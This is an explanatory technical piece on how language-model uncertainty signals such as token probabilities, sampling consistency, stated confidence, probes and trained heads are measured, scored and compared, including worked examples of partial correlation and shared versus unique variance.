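# Separating what a language model's uncertainty signals share from what each one adds

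## The five kinds of uncertainty signal and the question of what each adds

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers have therefore looked for uncertainty signals, which are numbers read from the model itself that track how likely an answer is to be right. A system with a good signal can decline to answer, look for more evidence or pass the question to a person when an answer is likely to be wrong.

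Five kinds of uncertainty signal are in common use. Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Sampling consistency is how much repeated answers to the same question agree. Verbal confidence is the number or phrase the model gives when asked how sure it is. A probe is a small classifier fitted to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing each token) without changing the model. A trained head is an extra output trained to predict correctness, often along with the rest of the model. Much of the later work builds on three papers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) covers option probabilities, self-evaluation and trained heads. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) covers stated confidence. *Detecting hallucinations in large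 language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) covers agreement in meaning.

The five kinds of signal can give quite different numbers for the same answer. Suppose someone asks a model which city was the capital of Brazil before Brasília, and it correctly answers "Rio de Janeiro".

### Token-probability confidence

At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and products shrink as answers grow, so a long answer would look doubtful merely for being long. The usual repair is to average the logarithms:

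c = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n]

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, normalised by length in this way to compare translations and speech transcripts of different lengths. Length normalisation is partly a convention, and Farquhar and colleagues note that it has had some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

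The answer "Rio de Janeiro" shows one drawback of length normalisation. Suppose the tokens "Rio", "de" and "Janeiro" had probabilities of 0.60, 0.98 and 0.99. Their product is 0.58, but the length-normalised figure is 0.83, because two nearly certain tokens raise the average even though "Rio" determined the answer.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the difficulty, since the answer is a single letter. Option probability is the chosen letter's share of the probability that falls on valid letters. If the letters for Salvador, Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo and Recife had probabilities of 0.20, 0.66, 0.06 and 0.03, the option probability of Rio would be 0.66 / 0.95, or 0.69. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models gave trustworthy probabilities when the prompt listed lettered answers, but much worse ones when "none of the above" replaced an option. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived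 Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several signals on 23 variants of open models. Option probability matched actual accuracy best on multiple-choice questions. When the models answered freely, without options, hedging phrases matched accuracy better than token probabilities averaged over the answer.

### Sampling consistency

Anyone who can see a model's text can measure sampling consistency. They put the same question to the model N times, with its random choice of tokens switched on, and count how often the answers agree; N = 10 is a common choice. Vote share is the size of the largest group of matching answers divided by N. Semantic entropy uses all the groups:

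H = −Σ P(g) log P(g)

The sum runs over groups g of answers with the same meaning, and P(g) is the share of answers in group g. H is zero when all the answers fall in one group and grows as they spread across groups. Farquhar and colleagues grouped two answers together when each implied the other in the context of the question, as judged by a language model.

Suppose ten samples name Rio seven times, Salvador twice and São Paulo once. Rio's vote share is 0.70, and the entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.80. Ten different cities would give an entropy of 2.30. If the seven Rio answers came in three wordings, used four times, twice and once, counting exact strings would raise the entropy from 0.80 to 1.47, even though the cities chosen were the same.

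Farquhar and colleagues offer two versions. One weights each group by the token probabilities of its members, while the other only counts answers, and the two performed about equally well. Counting is better for studying what sampling adds to token probabilities, because the weighted version already includes them. Names can also be misleading. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with what they call the model's conditional probabilities, but in effect they compared it with a vote share, because those probabilities were often unavailable for the commercial models they studied and they estimated them from ten sampled answers.

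A model that learned a common misconception will repeat it in every sample, so its answers will agree even though they are wrong. Both Farquhar and colleagues and *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) warn that sampling cannot catch this kind of error.

### Verbal confidence

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. Tian and colleagues had models give a probability with the answer or in a second round afterwards. They also had models choose a phrase from a list running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and converted the phrases to numbers using a survey of 123 people. In the Brazilian case, we assume the model states 95%.

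The quality of a model's stated confidence depends on when the model is asked and how much it has reasoned. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their probability of success before and after they answered. The later estimate was usually better, most clearly in mathematics. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found that the stated confidence of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-32B carried little information when the model answered immediately, and far more after it had written a few hundred tokens of reasoning.

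The widely used P(True) procedure of Kadavath and colleagues falls between asking a model how confident it is and reading its token probabilities. The model is given its own proposed answer with the options "True" and "False", and the signal is the probability it assigns to "True". A researcher who wants to separate verbal reports from token probabilities has to decide which category P(True) belongs in.

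### Probes and trained heads

A linear probe takes the activations at one layer and one token position, written as a vector h, and turns them into a probability:

P(correct) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit a set of answers that they already know to be right or wrong. If w · h + b came to 0.45 for the Brazilian answer, the probe would give 0.61. The activations can come from any moment, and Kale fitted probes to activations from before and after the answer. For 444 programming tasks, the probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict, before the model writes any code, whether the program will pass its tests.

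Training a head can also change the model itself. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. They then trained the head and the whole model together, and read the head's output, called P(IK), at the last token of the question. Suppose the head gives 0.52 for the question about Brazil. That score applies to the question, so it is the same for the answers "Rio de Janeiro" and "Salvador". Semantic entropy also gives one score per question, whereas token probabilities and stated confidence can differ between two answers to the same question.

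The heads in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) instead use attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on the ones before it. Training and the way of reading confidence can together make a large difference. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation with accuracy was 0.04 for the stated confidence of untrained models and 0.73 for a linear readout after fine-tuning. Both factors changed at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

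*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), describes what access to the model most of these methods need and how much computation they take to run. The table below mostly follows the survey and adds the invented readings.

| Signal | What it needs | Model calls per question | When someone reads it | Brazilian example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-probability confidence | Token probabilities | One | As the model answers | 0.83 (0.69 with options) |
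| Sampling consistency | Text only | About ten | After repeated answers | Vote share 0.70, entropy 0.80 |
| Verbal confidence | Text only | One, or two if asked separately | Before, with or after the answer | 0.95 |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | About one | Before, during or after the answer | 0.61 |
| Trained head | Model weights, labelled examples and a training run | About one, once trained | Before the answer for P(IK); after it in some designs | 0.52 |

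### Scoring a signal

Researchers can't tell from a single right answer which of these numbers was the best. They need many answers, each labeled 1 for right or 0 for wrong. For code, a program's tests can supply the label. Free text is harder to label, because requiring an exact match would reject "Rio" when the reference answer is "Rio de Janeiro". Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judge whether two answers were equivalent. This has become common practice, but it introduces errors of its own.

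Discrimination is a signal's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because high entropy means doubt, researchers reverse its sign before computing AUROC.

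Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the answers that receive 80%, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nⱼ / n) × |accuracyⱼ − mean confidenceⱼ|

where nⱼ is the number of answers in bin j and n is the total. The choice of bins affects the result. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each of ten bins, while Hobelsberger and colleagues cut the scale into ten equal widths.

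The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the confidence cᵢ and the label zᵢ:

Brier = (1 / n) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a constant 0.5 earns 0.25. The score reflects calibration and discrimination together.

These measures can disagree about which signal is better. Suppose a model answers 650 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a signal gives 0.65 to every answer. The signal is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.23, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A signal that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but its ECE and Brier score are both 0.34, worse than the constant signal's. Tian and colleagues also show that a signal can have a low ECE without being useful, using the example of a random guesser that always reports 50% confidence on two-way questions.

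Real signals can have both poor calibration and poor discrimination. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the school arithmetic problems of the GSM8K dataset. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8% while 65% of its answers were right, and its AUROC was 0.548. Rescaling the scores without changing their order can fix calibration, but it leaves AUROC unchanged. Discrimination is therefore the better measure of what information a signal holds.

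### Why separate scores leave the question open

Most comparisons of signals end in a ranking, but the rankings vary between studies. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.891 for sampling consistency and 0.694 for a length-normalised token measure, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on GSM8K. Hobelsberger and colleagues found the reverse order on TriviaQA, with 0.841 for the probability of the whole answer and 0.793 for consistency. Even a stable ranking would not show whether a lower-scoring signal catches errors that the top one misses.

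Similar scores also don't show whether methods miss the same errors or quite different ones. Across 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe on the final hidden state.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. Token-probability confidence is low on 100 of the wrong answers and high on everything else. Verbal confidence is also low on 100 wrong answers and high on the rest, so each signal has an AUROC of 0.75. If both signals flag the same 100 errors, using them together adds nothing, and the other 100 errors go unnoticed. If the two sets of errors don't overlap, the signals together flag all 200. The AUROC scores are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires comparing the signals answer by answer.

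What each signal adds can be measured by splitting the variance it explains into shared and unique parts. A signal explains variation in correctness to the extent that it helps predict which answers are right. Suppose token-probability confidence explains 20% of the variation on its own, sampling consistency explains 25%, and a regression that uses both explains 28%. Sampling consistency then has a unique share of 8% (28 minus 20), and token-probability confidence has a unique share of 3% (28 minus 25). The remaining 17% is shared, meaning that either signal can explain it without the other.

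The signals probably overlap a lot, because hard questions may lower token probabilities, make repeated answers vary more and reduce stated confidence all at once. In that case, each signal partly measures difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an example, in which hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to the comparison of answers across questions once question difficulty was among the predictors. The hidden states still helped to separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

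There are also reasons to expect signals to add something beyond what they share. For verbal confidence, these reasons depend on how the model produces the number. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, contrast a plain readout of token probabilities with a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. A plain readout would add nothing to the probabilities. Podolak and Verma favour another account, in which a reliable stated confidence summarises the alternatives the model wrote out while reasoning. If that is right, verbal confidence should overlap heavily with sampling consistency. The answer also matters in practice, because ten extra model calls are hard to justify if one call already supplies the same information.

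However, two noisy measurements of the same quantity will each seem to add something to the other because their errors partly cancel, so we need to know how repeatable each signal is before crediting it with separate information. What a signal adds may also concern something other than correctness, such as what the model will do next. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), verbal confidence predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

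## Collecting the signals on the same questions and checking that each is repeatable

To find out what each signal adds, researchers start from a table with one row per question, one column per signal and one column for the outcome they want to predict (the target). If two signals are measured on different answers, or if one is mostly noise, the signals will look more independent than they are, and later calculations can only partly correct this.

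### Choosing the target and the answer

Researchers usually try to predict whether an answer is correct, but Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree. Repeated answers can agree and still be wrong, so such a probe may miss many errors even if it predicts disagreement well.

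When the target is correctness, the rule for marking answers matters as much as the signals. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) had five small models reason step by step through ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions. Their program marked an answer correct only if the response, or its last line, began with the right letter. By that rule, accuracy was 10–20%, which is below chance. Searching the same responses for a stand-alone letter gave 47–71%. The stricter rule would have recorded hundreds of correct answers as errors in the target column.

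Every signal in a row also has to describe the same answer to the same question. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, call this the alignment rule and apply it to the token score, the stated confidence and the correctness label. Using a separate prompt for each signal can easily break it. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gave seven open models multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, using one prompt for token probabilities and another for stated confidence. The models chose the same option under both prompts on only 73% of the questions. On the rest, the two signals would differ partly because they describe different options.

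Researchers can study the greedy answer (the one the model writes when it always takes the most probable token), a randomly sampled answer, or the majority answer among several samples. The greedy answer is often the simplest choice because it has its own token probabilities, the model can state its confidence in it, and sampling consistency is the share of samples that match it. A majority answer may come in several wordings with different token probabilities, so the researcher has to pick one wording. In the Brazilian example, if the answer under study were a sampled "Salvador", the usual vote share of 0.70 would be the wrong measure of its consistency, because that is the share of samples that answered Rio.

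Even for a fixed answer, token probability depends on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang measured the token probabilities of answers from five open models on four datasets. They measured each answer in three contexts, including after the bare question and under the original prompt, which had produced both the answer and a confidence number. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 under the original prompt, with AUROCs of 0.568 and 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, on average higher than the token score's after the bare question but lower than its AUROC under the original prompt. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. Terranova and colleagues found a similar effect on option probabilities, whose average ECE was 0.11 under a plain prompt and 0.28 when the prompt included examples of hedged answers. If the token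 score will decide whether the model gives an answer, Kim and Kang advise measuring it under the prompt that produced that answer.

Probes, decision thresholds and calibration maps (which turn raw scores into probabilities) all need their own labelled data. Ghosh and colleagues used 60% of their questions for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. Without such a split, a probe with thousands of weights could fit chance patterns in the sample and seem to add information that stated confidence lacks. All versions of a question should be in the same part of the split. Grimbly posed each question in several languages and option orders, and kept each question's versions together when resampling to compute error margins, because treating them as independent would have made the results look too precise.

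### Missing and uninformative reports

Signals can be compared on the same questions only where every signal was measured, which can exclude many questions. Ghosh and colleagues had 3,000 test questions across 30 model-dataset pairs, but only 842 questions, from 10 of those pairs, had all three of the signals they studied.

The lost questions are rarely a random selection. Grimbly's main comparison of token probabilities kept 479 questions, 79 of them in elementary mathematics. The same comparison for stated confidence kept 389, only 9 of them in that subject, because the program that reads the replies often could not find both an answer and a number. In the African languages, the stated-confidence prompt was less accurate than the token-probability prompt when unreadable replies counted as wrong, but slightly more accurate on questions where both replies were readable.

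Averages can hide how often a signal is missing. Karmakar and Chatterjee could read a confidence number in anywhere from 0.2% to 100% of Mistral 7B's replies, depending on the dataset and the wording of the question. They left out any combination of model, dataset and prompt with fewer than 80% readable replies, because the readable ones then no longer represent the whole set. Researchers should therefore report how many questions lack each signal and, ideally, how accurate the model was on those questions.

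Readable reports can still be nearly constant. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values on a scale from 0 to 100. For every model, the three most common values made up more than 78% of the reports. AUROC remained relatively high, so coarse reports can still separate right answers from wrong ones. (Replacing the stated number with an average over the probabilities of its digits gives much finer values, as *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found.)

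Small models can do much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven such models on 524 trivia questions, and all seven failed its validity screen. Token probabilities explained less than 1% of the variation in their stated confidence. Because the stated confidence hardly varied, this result is weak evidence about whether the two signals hold different information.

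*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows a screening method from clinical personality tests, which check for distorted response patterns before anyone interprets the results. After each answer, 20 models chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. Four of the 20 failed the screen, which flagged any model that kept at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdrew at least half of its right ones, or withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones.

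We would treat such a flag as a reason to look closer, not as grounds for deleting the signal. DeepSeek-R1 failed the screen because its decisions to keep an answer correlated with correctness at −0.80. Taken at face value, those decisions are a bad report of confidence, but they would be very informative in a regression, which would reverse their sign. The screen can also miss useless signals. It passed a simulated model that kept a random 80% of its answers, regardless of whether they were correct.

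### Repeatability and attenuation

Repeatability is the share of a signal's variance that recurs when researchers repeat the measurement. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes two ways to test it. Test-retest reliability compares independent runs of one prompt, and parallel-forms reliability compares differently worded prompts with the same meaning. The tests are still necessary at temperature 0, which removes the random choice of tokens, because rounding differences in the hardware and unannounced model updates can still change the output.

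Repeatability can vary a lot between models. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations can worsen distributional fit* (2026), models answered survey questions in the role of 340 respondents, ten times for each. The intraclass correlation, a standard estimate of repeatability, was 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini on one question and 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. These were survey answers, so the figures for confidence reports could be quite different.

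A signal can be repeatable on one prompt but change when the prompt is reworded. For example, a model without random sampling may state 95% confidence every time it sees one wording and 70% when it sees another. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent prompts moved stated confidence enough to change decisions based on a threshold. Confidence can also depend on how the answer is written. When Kim and Kang gave models correct answers to rate, the dataset's standard form received 0.114 more confidence on average than a listed alternative.

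A signal can change little between prompts without being highly repeatable. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten confidence methods on 11 models and found that most gave similar scores when the prompt changed but the answer kept its meaning. Its measure is based on the standard deviation of the scores across prompts. A model that always states 95% would do perfectly on this measure, but its stated confidence doesn't differ between questions, so a second measurement would have no differences to reproduce.

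We can calculate part of the noise in sampling consistency in advance. Suppose the true chance that a sample matches the greedy answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Its variance is then 1/12, and counting matches in N samples adds an average noise variance of 1/(6N). Repeatability is therefore N / (N + 2), which gives 0.83 for ten samples and 0.95 for forty. Real questions won't follow this spread exactly, but the calculation suggests that ten samples already capture most of the signal. This fits Grimbly's finding that, for three models, increasing the number of samples from 10 to 40 raised AUROC in the African languages by at most 0.024.

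Noise lowers the correlation between two signals, an effect known as attenuation. Think of each reading as a stable part plus random error. If the errors have nothing to do with each other or with the stable parts, they add nothing to the covariance of the two signals, but they do increase both variances. Dividing the same covariance by larger standard deviations gives a smaller correlation:

r_observed = r_true × √(R₁ × R₂)

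Here R₁ and R₂ are the repeatabilities of the two signals. Suppose stated confidence has a repeatability of 0.50, sampling consistency has 0.72, and their stable parts correlate at 0.80. The square root of 0.50 × 0.72 is 0.60, so the researcher will observe a correlation of 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. Even if the stable parts correlated perfectly, the observed correlation would be only 0.60.

Dividing 0.48 by 0.60 recovers the true figure, but only when the errors are independent. If a researcher reads token probability and stated confidence from the same sampled response, one odd sample can lower both, and the observed correlation may be too high. (Noise does different damage when a noisy signal serves as a control, because part of what it should remove stays behind.)

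### The Ghosh, Kumar and Garg audit

Ghosh and colleagues applied many of these checks in an audit of stated confidence, sampling consistency and probes. They pre-registered their hypotheses and pass rules before seeing the results. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on six tiers of questions. Three tiers required recall: facts about popular subjects from PopQA, facts about obscure ones, and the difficult short questions of SimpleQA. The other three required reasoning: GSM8K, easier MATH problems and harder MATH problems. Each of the 30 combinations of model and tier had 500 questions. People checked 200 of the automatic grades and agreed with 195. The other five were correct math answers that the grader had rejected because of their formatting.

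The models expressed confidence in three formats. Format A was a number from 0 to 100, and Format B was one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". In Format C, the model could answer or pass. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass earned nothing. The pre-registered rule required a rank correlation (a correlation between the orders of two sets of scores) of at least 0.60 between every pair of formats. The correlations were 0.126 for A and B, −0.069 for A and C, and 0.247 for B and C.

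Part of the reason is that replies in Format A barely varied, with 13,121 of 15,000 at 90 or above. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of those questions in Format C. With a 90% chance of being right, answering would earn 0.7 points on average, so passing makes no sense if the stated number is a real estimate. The 7-billion-parameter base model, which had no instruction tuning, used essentially two of the five labels in Format B, so Ghosh and colleagues excluded its verbal reports and could not make their planned comparison of base and instruction-tuned models.

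To compare the signals on the 842 shared questions, Ghosh and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, as they do for ECE. Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in the bins. (Statisticians call this term "reliability", but it has nothing to do with repeatability.) The other two parts are:

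resolution = Σ (nⱼ / n) × (accuracyⱼ − overall accuracy)²

uncertainty = overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy)

Resolution measures how far the bins differ in accuracy. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a signal divides them into two equal halves with accuracies of 80% and 40%. Resolution is then 0.04. A signal that gives every answer the same score has a resolution of 0. Uncertainty is the variance of the correctness labels, which is 0.24 here and doesn't depend on the signal. Dividing resolution by uncertainty gives the share of the variance in correctness that the binned signal explains, here 0.04 / 0.24, or 17%.

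On the 842 questions, the models were right 28.15% of the time, so uncertainty was 0.202. The table gives the results with ten bins, and we calculated the share explained.

| Signal | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Share of variance explained | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence (Format B) | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 16% | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 25% | 0.152 |
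| Sampling consistency | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 31% | 0.147 |

Verbal confidence had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score. After calibration, its values stayed close to each cell's average accuracy, which kept its ECE low but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Sampling consistency was the worst calibrated of the three but had the best Brier score, because its resolution was twice that of verbal confidence.

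The three shares can't be added because the signals overlap. They may also be too high. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each signal within each cell, and a score that only gave every question its cell's average accuracy would have some resolution when the cells are pooled. Some of the 16% for verbal confidence may come from this.

The same issue affects the correlations between signals. Across all cells, raw verbal confidence and the raw probe score had a rank correlation of 0.086. After calibration within each cell, the pooled correlation was 0.83. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between cells. Suppose two equally large cells have accuracies of 20% and 70%. Calibration centres both signals on 0.20 in the first cell and on 0.70 in the second. If each signal has a standard deviation of 0.10 within each cell and the two are uncorrelated there, the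 pooled correlation is still 0.86. Correlations should therefore be computed within each cell before they are averaged.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared each probe with a bag-of-words classifier trained to predict the same label. This classifier uses only which words a question contains and how distinctive they are. At the earliest layer where the probe reached an AUROC of 0.65, it did no better than the bag of words in 9 of the 11 recall cells that passed their checks. A probe at an early layer can therefore appear to measure the model's internal uncertainty when it mostly reflects the topic of the question. At its best layer, the probe had a higher AUROC than the bag of words in all 11 cells, although choosing the best of 21 depths favours the probe somewhat.

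Probes became informative at about 7% of the model's depth on average for recall and 28% for reasoning. These figures come from a finer analysis that Ghosh and colleagues designed after seeing their first results, and GSM8K accounts for much of the difference. They also looked for distinct types of disagreement, and found 86 questions with low verbal confidence and high sampling consistency but only 9 with the reverse. That imbalance mostly resulted from the 0.5 cutoff, which calibrated verbal confidence almost never crossed. All five models belong to one family and are small by current standards, so the numbers may not carry over to larger models.

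### Reading a low correlation

Other studies have also found weak raw correlations between verbal confidence and token probabilities. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) studied translations from English into five languages. Human annotators had marked the errors in these translations. Two models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, rated the translations in five ways, such as giving a number for each word or listing doubtful passages. Averaged over the languages, the ratings' rank correlations with token probability and with entropy ranged from −0.07 to 0.17. Neither kind of signal was good at finding errors, and the two performed about equally.

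Several things could explain such low figures. Token probability can be low when two synonyms compete, even though both would be correct. The stated numbers were also coarse, all multiples of 0.1. And each word's rating applied to all of its tokens, whose probabilities can differ a lot.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, compared token probabilities with the model's own statement that it was "certain" or "uncertain" in eight combinations of model and dataset. Across individual questions, the rank correlations were between 0.13 and 0.38. When they sorted the questions by token probability, divided them into ten groups and correlated the group averages, the correlation rose to 0.75 or more in six of the eight combinations. Averaging removes noise but also real differences between questions, so the higher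 correlations describe the overall trend and can't replace the question-level ones.

A report with only two values also limits how high the correlation can be. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct output "uncertain" on 19% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset. Even if those had been exactly the questions with the lowest token probabilities, the rank correlation would have been about 0.68. The observed value of 0.23 is well below that, so having only two values explains only part of the low correlation.

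A low raw correlation shows that one signal can't replace the other under the prompts in use. Ranking answers by stated confidence instead of token probabilities, for example, would give a different order. It doesn't show that the second signal adds anything useful, because random numbers would also have a correlation near zero with token probabilities. Noise can also hide a strong relationship, though probably not in every case. The best agreement between two verbal formats in the Ghosh audit was 0.247. If we use that as a rough repeatability for verbal confidence and assume the probe is perfectly repeatable, the attenuation formula raises the correlation of 0.086 only to about 0.17.

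High correlations can mislead as well, because two signals may correlate only because both track how hard the questions are. Xia and colleagues simulated a confidence score based on the difficulty of each question but not on the answer. It had an AUROC of 0.83 and almost perfect calibration. Two such signals would correlate strongly, yet neither could distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

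## Calculating shared and unique variance

The correlation between two signals is weak evidence about what either one adds. A more direct way to test verbal confidence is to check whether, among answers with the same token probability, those with higher stated confidence are right more often. Few answers have exactly the same token probability, so researchers use regression to make the comparison across all answers at once.

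Suppose that, across a set of answers, correctness correlates at 0.50 with token probability and at 0.35 with verbal confidence, and the two signals correlate at 0.50 with each other.

### Partial correlation

Write Y for correctness, T for token probability and V for verbal confidence. The partial correlation of V with Y, controlling for T, is:

r(YV·T) = (r_YV − r_YT × r_VT) / √[(1 − r_YT²)(1 − r_VT²)]

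The product r_YT × r_VT is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. Verbal confidence would have this correlation with correctness if its link with token probability were the only reason the two were correlated. Subtracting 0.25 from the observed correlation of 0.35 leaves 0.10. The denominator is 0.75, so the partial correlation is 0.10 / 0.75 = 0.13.

Residuals give the same number and make it easier to see what the formula does. Put all three variables on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best straight-line prediction of one variable from another is then the correlation times the predictor, so token probability predicts both V and Y as 0.50 × T. Subtracting the predictions gives the residuals:

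e_V = V − 0.50T and e_Y = Y − 0.50T

Suppose an answer's token probability is 1 standard deviation above average, which predicts a stated confidence 0.5 standard deviations above average. If the stated confidence is actually 1.2 standard deviations above average, the residual is 0.7. The model stated more confidence than it usually does at that token probability.

The covariance of the two residuals is 0.35 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.10. Each has a variance of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Their correlation is therefore 0.10 / 0.75 = 0.13, as before.

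The residual of verbal confidence is uncorrelated with token probability but still correlates 0.87 with the original verbal confidence. A plot of the residual against the original would show little change, even though the residual has lost most of the original's association with correctness.

### Semi-partial correlation and shares of variance

A researcher can also residualise verbal confidence and leave correctness as it was. The result is the semi-partial correlation, here 0.10 / √0.75 = 0.115. Its square, 0.013, is exactly the amount by which R² rises when verbal confidence joins a regression that already contains token probability. (R² is the share of the target's variance that a regression explains.)

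For two signals, R² also follows from the three correlations:

R² = (r_YT² + r_YV² − 2 × r_YT × r_YV × r_VT) / (1 − r_VT²)

This gives 0.1975 / 0.75 = 0.263. Token probability alone explains 0.50² = 0.250 and verbal confidence alone explains 0.35² = 0.1225. Subtraction gives the three parts:

| Part | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to token probability | 0.263 − 0.1225 | 0.141 |
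| Unique to verbal confidence | 0.263 − 0.250 | 0.013 |
| Shared | 0.250 + 0.1225 − 0.263 | 0.109 |

Verbal confidence explains about 12% of the variance by itself, but token probability already supplies 11 of those 12 points.

The squared partial correlation is larger than the unique share, 0.018 against 0.013, because its denominator is only the 75% of variance that token probability left unexplained. Stoffel, Nakagawa and Schielzeth (2021) object to this measure in *partR2* because its denominator changes with the other predictors. If the other signals explained 60% of the variance instead of 25%, the same contribution of 0.013 would give a squared partial correlation of 0.033. We think the semi-partial correlation is better for measuring how much a signal adds, while the partial correlation is suited to checking whether two things are still related once a third is held constant.

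Regression weights are a poor substitute for calculating shared and unique variance. The standardised weights in this example are 0.43 for token probability and 0.13 for verbal confidence, and their squares add up to only 0.21. Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012), in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, point out that the variance two signals both explain can be counted in the weight of just one of them.

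### Suppression and negative shares

If verbal confidence correlates only 0.10 with correctness and the other two correlations stay at 0.50, the numerator becomes 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15. The partial correlation is then −0.20 and the semi-partial correlation is −0.17. Higher stated confidence still goes with slightly higher accuracy across all the answers, but with lower accuracy among answers that have the same token probability.

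Total R² is now 0.28. The part unique to token probability is 0.27, and the part unique to verbal confidence is 0.03. The shared part is 0.25 + 0.01 − 0.28 = −0.02.

The variance that two signals share is calculated indirectly, by adding the variance each explains alone and subtracting the variance they explain together. The result is negative when the signals explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone, so a negative value is not necessarily a mistake.

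This can happen when one signal helps to remove something irrelevant from another, an effect statisticians call suppression. For example, token probability and verbal confidence might both rise when an answer uses common, fluent wording, whether or not the answer is true. If token probability also reflects the evidence for the answer and verbal confidence mostly reflects the wording, subtracting some verbal confidence from token probability removes part of the effect of wording. The regression does this by giving verbal confidence a weight of −0.20 and raising the weight of token probability from 0.50 to 0.60.

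Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, give the exact condition for the sign to reverse when all three correlations are positive and verbal confidence is the weaker predictor:

r_VT > r_YV / r_YT

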